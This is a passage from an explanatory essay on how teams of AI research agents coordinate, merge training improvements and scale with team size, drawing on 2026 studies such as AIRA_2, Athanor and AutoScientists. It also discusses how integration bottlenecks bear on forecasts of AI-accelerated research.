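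Some queues also come from poor organization. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that runs over a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each graphics processor, yet the processors were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved one while still compiling code and starting up. Moving compilation outside the reservation, along with several other changes, raised the number of candidates tested per hour 3.6-fold with the same processors. Adding more agents would probably have made the original queue longer.

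Agents can also retune a recipe while combining changes. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent sorted its past NanoGPT experiments by loss and combined small improvements that seemed independent. When it halved the batch size, it also lowered the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.027 and adjusted the final part of the schedule. With the old settings, the smaller batch would have done worse than the original recipe. On an image task, the agent found that lower-precision arithmetic, which seemed to offer little more than speed, freed enough memory for a deeper network. Two other techniques then began to help. Together these changes raised accuracy from 82.38% to 84.03%, and the gain collapsed if any one was missing.

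*Learning from Research* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent's harness, the software that controls a language model's tools and memory. The system tests new versions of five modules separately, ranks the possible combinations by the additive prediction (the sum of the separate gains), and tests only the most promising ones. The ranking needs no extra tests because it reuses existing results. The system can also keep the old version of a module if the new version's gain disappears in combination.

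In *EvolveNet* (2026), several agents improve copies of a harness in parallel, a dedicated agent merges their changes, and the system uses a validation test to decide whether to keep the result. In one experiment, it accepted the first merge and rejected a later one that made performance worse. The final harness answered 72.7% of test questions correctly, up from 62.7% for the original. But the best agent's harness scored 72.0%, and the merged harness did better than it on ten questions and worse on nine. Most of the gain therefore came from the parallel search, with almost no measurable improvement from merging.

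Other teams work without a dedicated integrator. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives each agent its own part of the recipe and a shared record of results. This should reduce conflicting code edits, but it can't prevent interactions between parts, such as the one between Muon and Sengupta's hybrid layers.

In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents coordinated through Git, a system for recording versions of code, with no assigned tasks or central planner. They tried to set the parameters of a new model using 141 existing ones, without any training. In nearly 12 days they published 1,703 contributions. The best method descended from 145 of these, which came from 15 accounts, so the agents built on each other's work. They also posted 165 checks of other accounts' results and reported no failures, but the checks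 covered only 95 contributions, or about 6%. After five days of concentrated search, Zhang and colleagues added a display of neglected directions and told eight agents to read it first. Within a day, agents were exploring a neglected part of the model.

Coordination takes effort. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a robot and let the agents copy and merge each other's training recipes through Git. As the team grew, the agents spent more of their time summarizing each other's work and less running the robots. Eight agents also used far more than eight times as many language-model tokens per minute as one.

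### How results change with the number of agents

Several studies tested teams of different sizes. *AIRA_2* (2026) ran agents on machine learning competitions and scored them by percentile rank. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) had parallel workers improve a reinforcement-learning recipe for math problems. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) included a small language-model training task based on nanochat. *AutoScientists* (2026) used the same kind of task, with three agents proposing experiments and six running them.

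| Study | Team sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AIRA_2* | 4 and 8 | 71.2% and 71.8% after 24 hours |
| *The Agentic Scientist* | 1, 2 and 4 | Two matched one worker's best score in under half the time; four brought no further gain |
| *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* | 1 and 4 | No gain on the language-model task |
| *AutoScientists* | 1 and 9 | Same loss after 34 experiments instead of 65 |
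| Xiao and colleagues, pushing task | 1 and 8 | About two hours instead of five |

These yields are well below proportional to the number of workers, but failed combinations may not be the reason. *The Agentic Scientist* suggests that larger groups of workers concentrated on similar small improvements. Four agents did help on the other three tasks in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, raising the average best score on one of them by 21%. None of these comparisons separates time lost to duplicated ideas from time lost to changes that wouldn't combine.

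*AutoScientists* is closest to the queue argument, because its agents tested changes in parallel against one shared recipe. They repeated small improvements with a second seed before accepting them. Its figures count experiments rather than hours, so the advantage over a single agent came from choosing better experiments. In another test, the team and the single agent both started from an already improved recipe. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent accepted none in 100. One of the seven was only a remeasurement of the starting recipe, but the team still found several changes that worked together.

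When the *AutoScientists* agents worked alone, without seeing each other's results, they achieved 72% of the full team's reduction in loss. Agents that shared results but had to stay in fixed teams did no better. Sharing results was therefore not enough. The agents also had to move to more productive areas as the search progressed.

*AIRA_2* found a clearer benefit from sharing. Eight agents working independently levelled off at the score that a single agent eventually reached. Eight agents that could build on each other's solutions beat a single agent given the same total computation, by 3.1 points after 24 processor-hours and 7.5 points after 144.

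Sharing findings works best when agents can tell which ones are good. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports that five communicating agents solved 8.0% of a set of puzzle games, about as many as the best of 33 independent agents. In a contest to make the smallest accurate image classifier, four communicating agents produced one of 1,957 bytes, while the best independent agent needed 3,160. But independent agents did better on small budgets, before the benefits of communication outweighed its overhead. On a task without a reliable measure of progress, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Many training improvements are similarly hard to verify, because their gains are close in size to the variation between random seeds.

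### Four agents improving one model

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of agents merging training improvements. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight graphics processors, spent 104 hours improving a model with 4 billion parameters. The measure of progress was the model's average score on six tasks, which started at 16.1.

For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read each other's files but left no notes and used none of each other's models. The researchers then told them that the result would count for the whole team, and 56 seconds later one agent fetched a teammate's model. Within hours, all four were using one agent's fix for a fault that made the model repeat itself. A teammate's score rose from 52.2 to 56.5 after 25 more training steps with the fix, although some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

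The best model that a single agent had trained scored 61.7. Averaging the parameters of several agents' models and adjusting the result raised the best score to 65.5, and further training and averaging raised it to 66.1. After hour 21, every new best model combined work from several agents. Merging took little labour, since the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning.

Progress still slowed sharply. The score reached 60 within a day but rose only about seven more points in the next three days. Zhou and colleagues blame a lack of different ideas. All four agents had chosen the same main source of training data in the first hour, so they were later averaging closely related models. When one agent trained a model on other data to add variety, that model scored about 55, and merging it with the main line lowered the team's score on logic problems.

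This suggests that four identical agents can run out of distinct ideas before integration becomes the limit. Zhou and colleagues didn't run a similar team without sharing, so nobody knows how much merging added overall. The agents also averaged finished models rather than combining several changes into one recipe.

### Why proofs are easier to combine

Mathematics written for a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, largely avoids this problem. If one agent proves that A implies B, and another proves that B implies C, then A implies C, and nobody has to test the combination. Later theorems can't make either proof wrong. Many agents can therefore work on separate parts once they agree on what each part must prove.

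Some integration work remains. Two agents may define the same concept differently, and then their results won't fit together. But the checker rejects the combination at once, and the agents can usually see where the mismatch is without having to train a model for two days and then decide whether a difference of 0.01 nats is noise.

A measured training gain is a weaker kind of result, because a change that lowers loss by 0.02 on one baseline may not do so on another. Ordinary software falls between the two. Tests can show that merged code runs and gives the expected outputs, but a training program can pass all its tests and still produce a slightly worse model.

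### Integration in forecasts of faster research

Forecasts of AI-accelerated research often borrow a formula from the economics of growth. The rate of progress is proportional to

L^λ

where L is the amount of research labour working in parallel and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.7, it makes progress 25 times as fast. Economists call the loss the "stepping on toes" effect, with duplicated work as the usual example. The formula has no separate term for integration, so any delay from that has to be part of λ.

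Treating integration this way matters because the formula puts no upper limit on the speedup. Suppose a lab finds changes exactly as fast as it can integrate them, and AI agents then make discovery 100 times faster and integration ten times faster. The recipe can improve only ten times as fast, which is also what the formula gives with λ at 0.5. If discovery then becomes another 100 times faster and integration doesn't, the formula gives a total speedup of 100, but the queue still limits it to ten. A value of λ that fits past research could therefore overestimate the progress of much larger teams. It could also underestimate it, if agents speed up integration more than discovery.

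*AIRA_2* fitted a curve to the measured results of its agents. The percentile score is 100 × g/(g + 1), where

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here N is the number of agents and t is the time in hours. With base-10 logarithms, which match the published scores, the curve gives these scores after 24 hours: about 57% for one agent, 64% for two, 70% for four and 74% for eight. The actual score for eight was 71.8%, so going from four agents to eight helped less than the curve predicts.

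The same formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among agents. For 192 processor-hours, the best division is ten agents working about 19 hours each. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the amount of computation, so a lab with four times as much would do best with twice as many agents working twice as long.

*AIRA_2* interprets the number 4.854 as a property of how the team divides tasks, communicates and selects results. Researchers kept that number, adjusted the other two numbers using runs of a newer language model with one and two agents, and predicted the scores for eight agents with a typical error of 3.6 points. The number is useful for planning a similar team, but it combines the effect of integration with everything else that affects teamwork.

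Ilin and Richtárik do treat merging as a separate factor. In their theory, the speed of progress depends on how much improvement is available from changing single parts, how well each agent searches, and how well the proposals combine. The theory describes one team's search, not the progress of a whole field, but a forecast could use the same three factors. A lab could estimate how well proposals combine by recording, in its own integration tests, what share of the individual gains is retained in bundles of different sizes.
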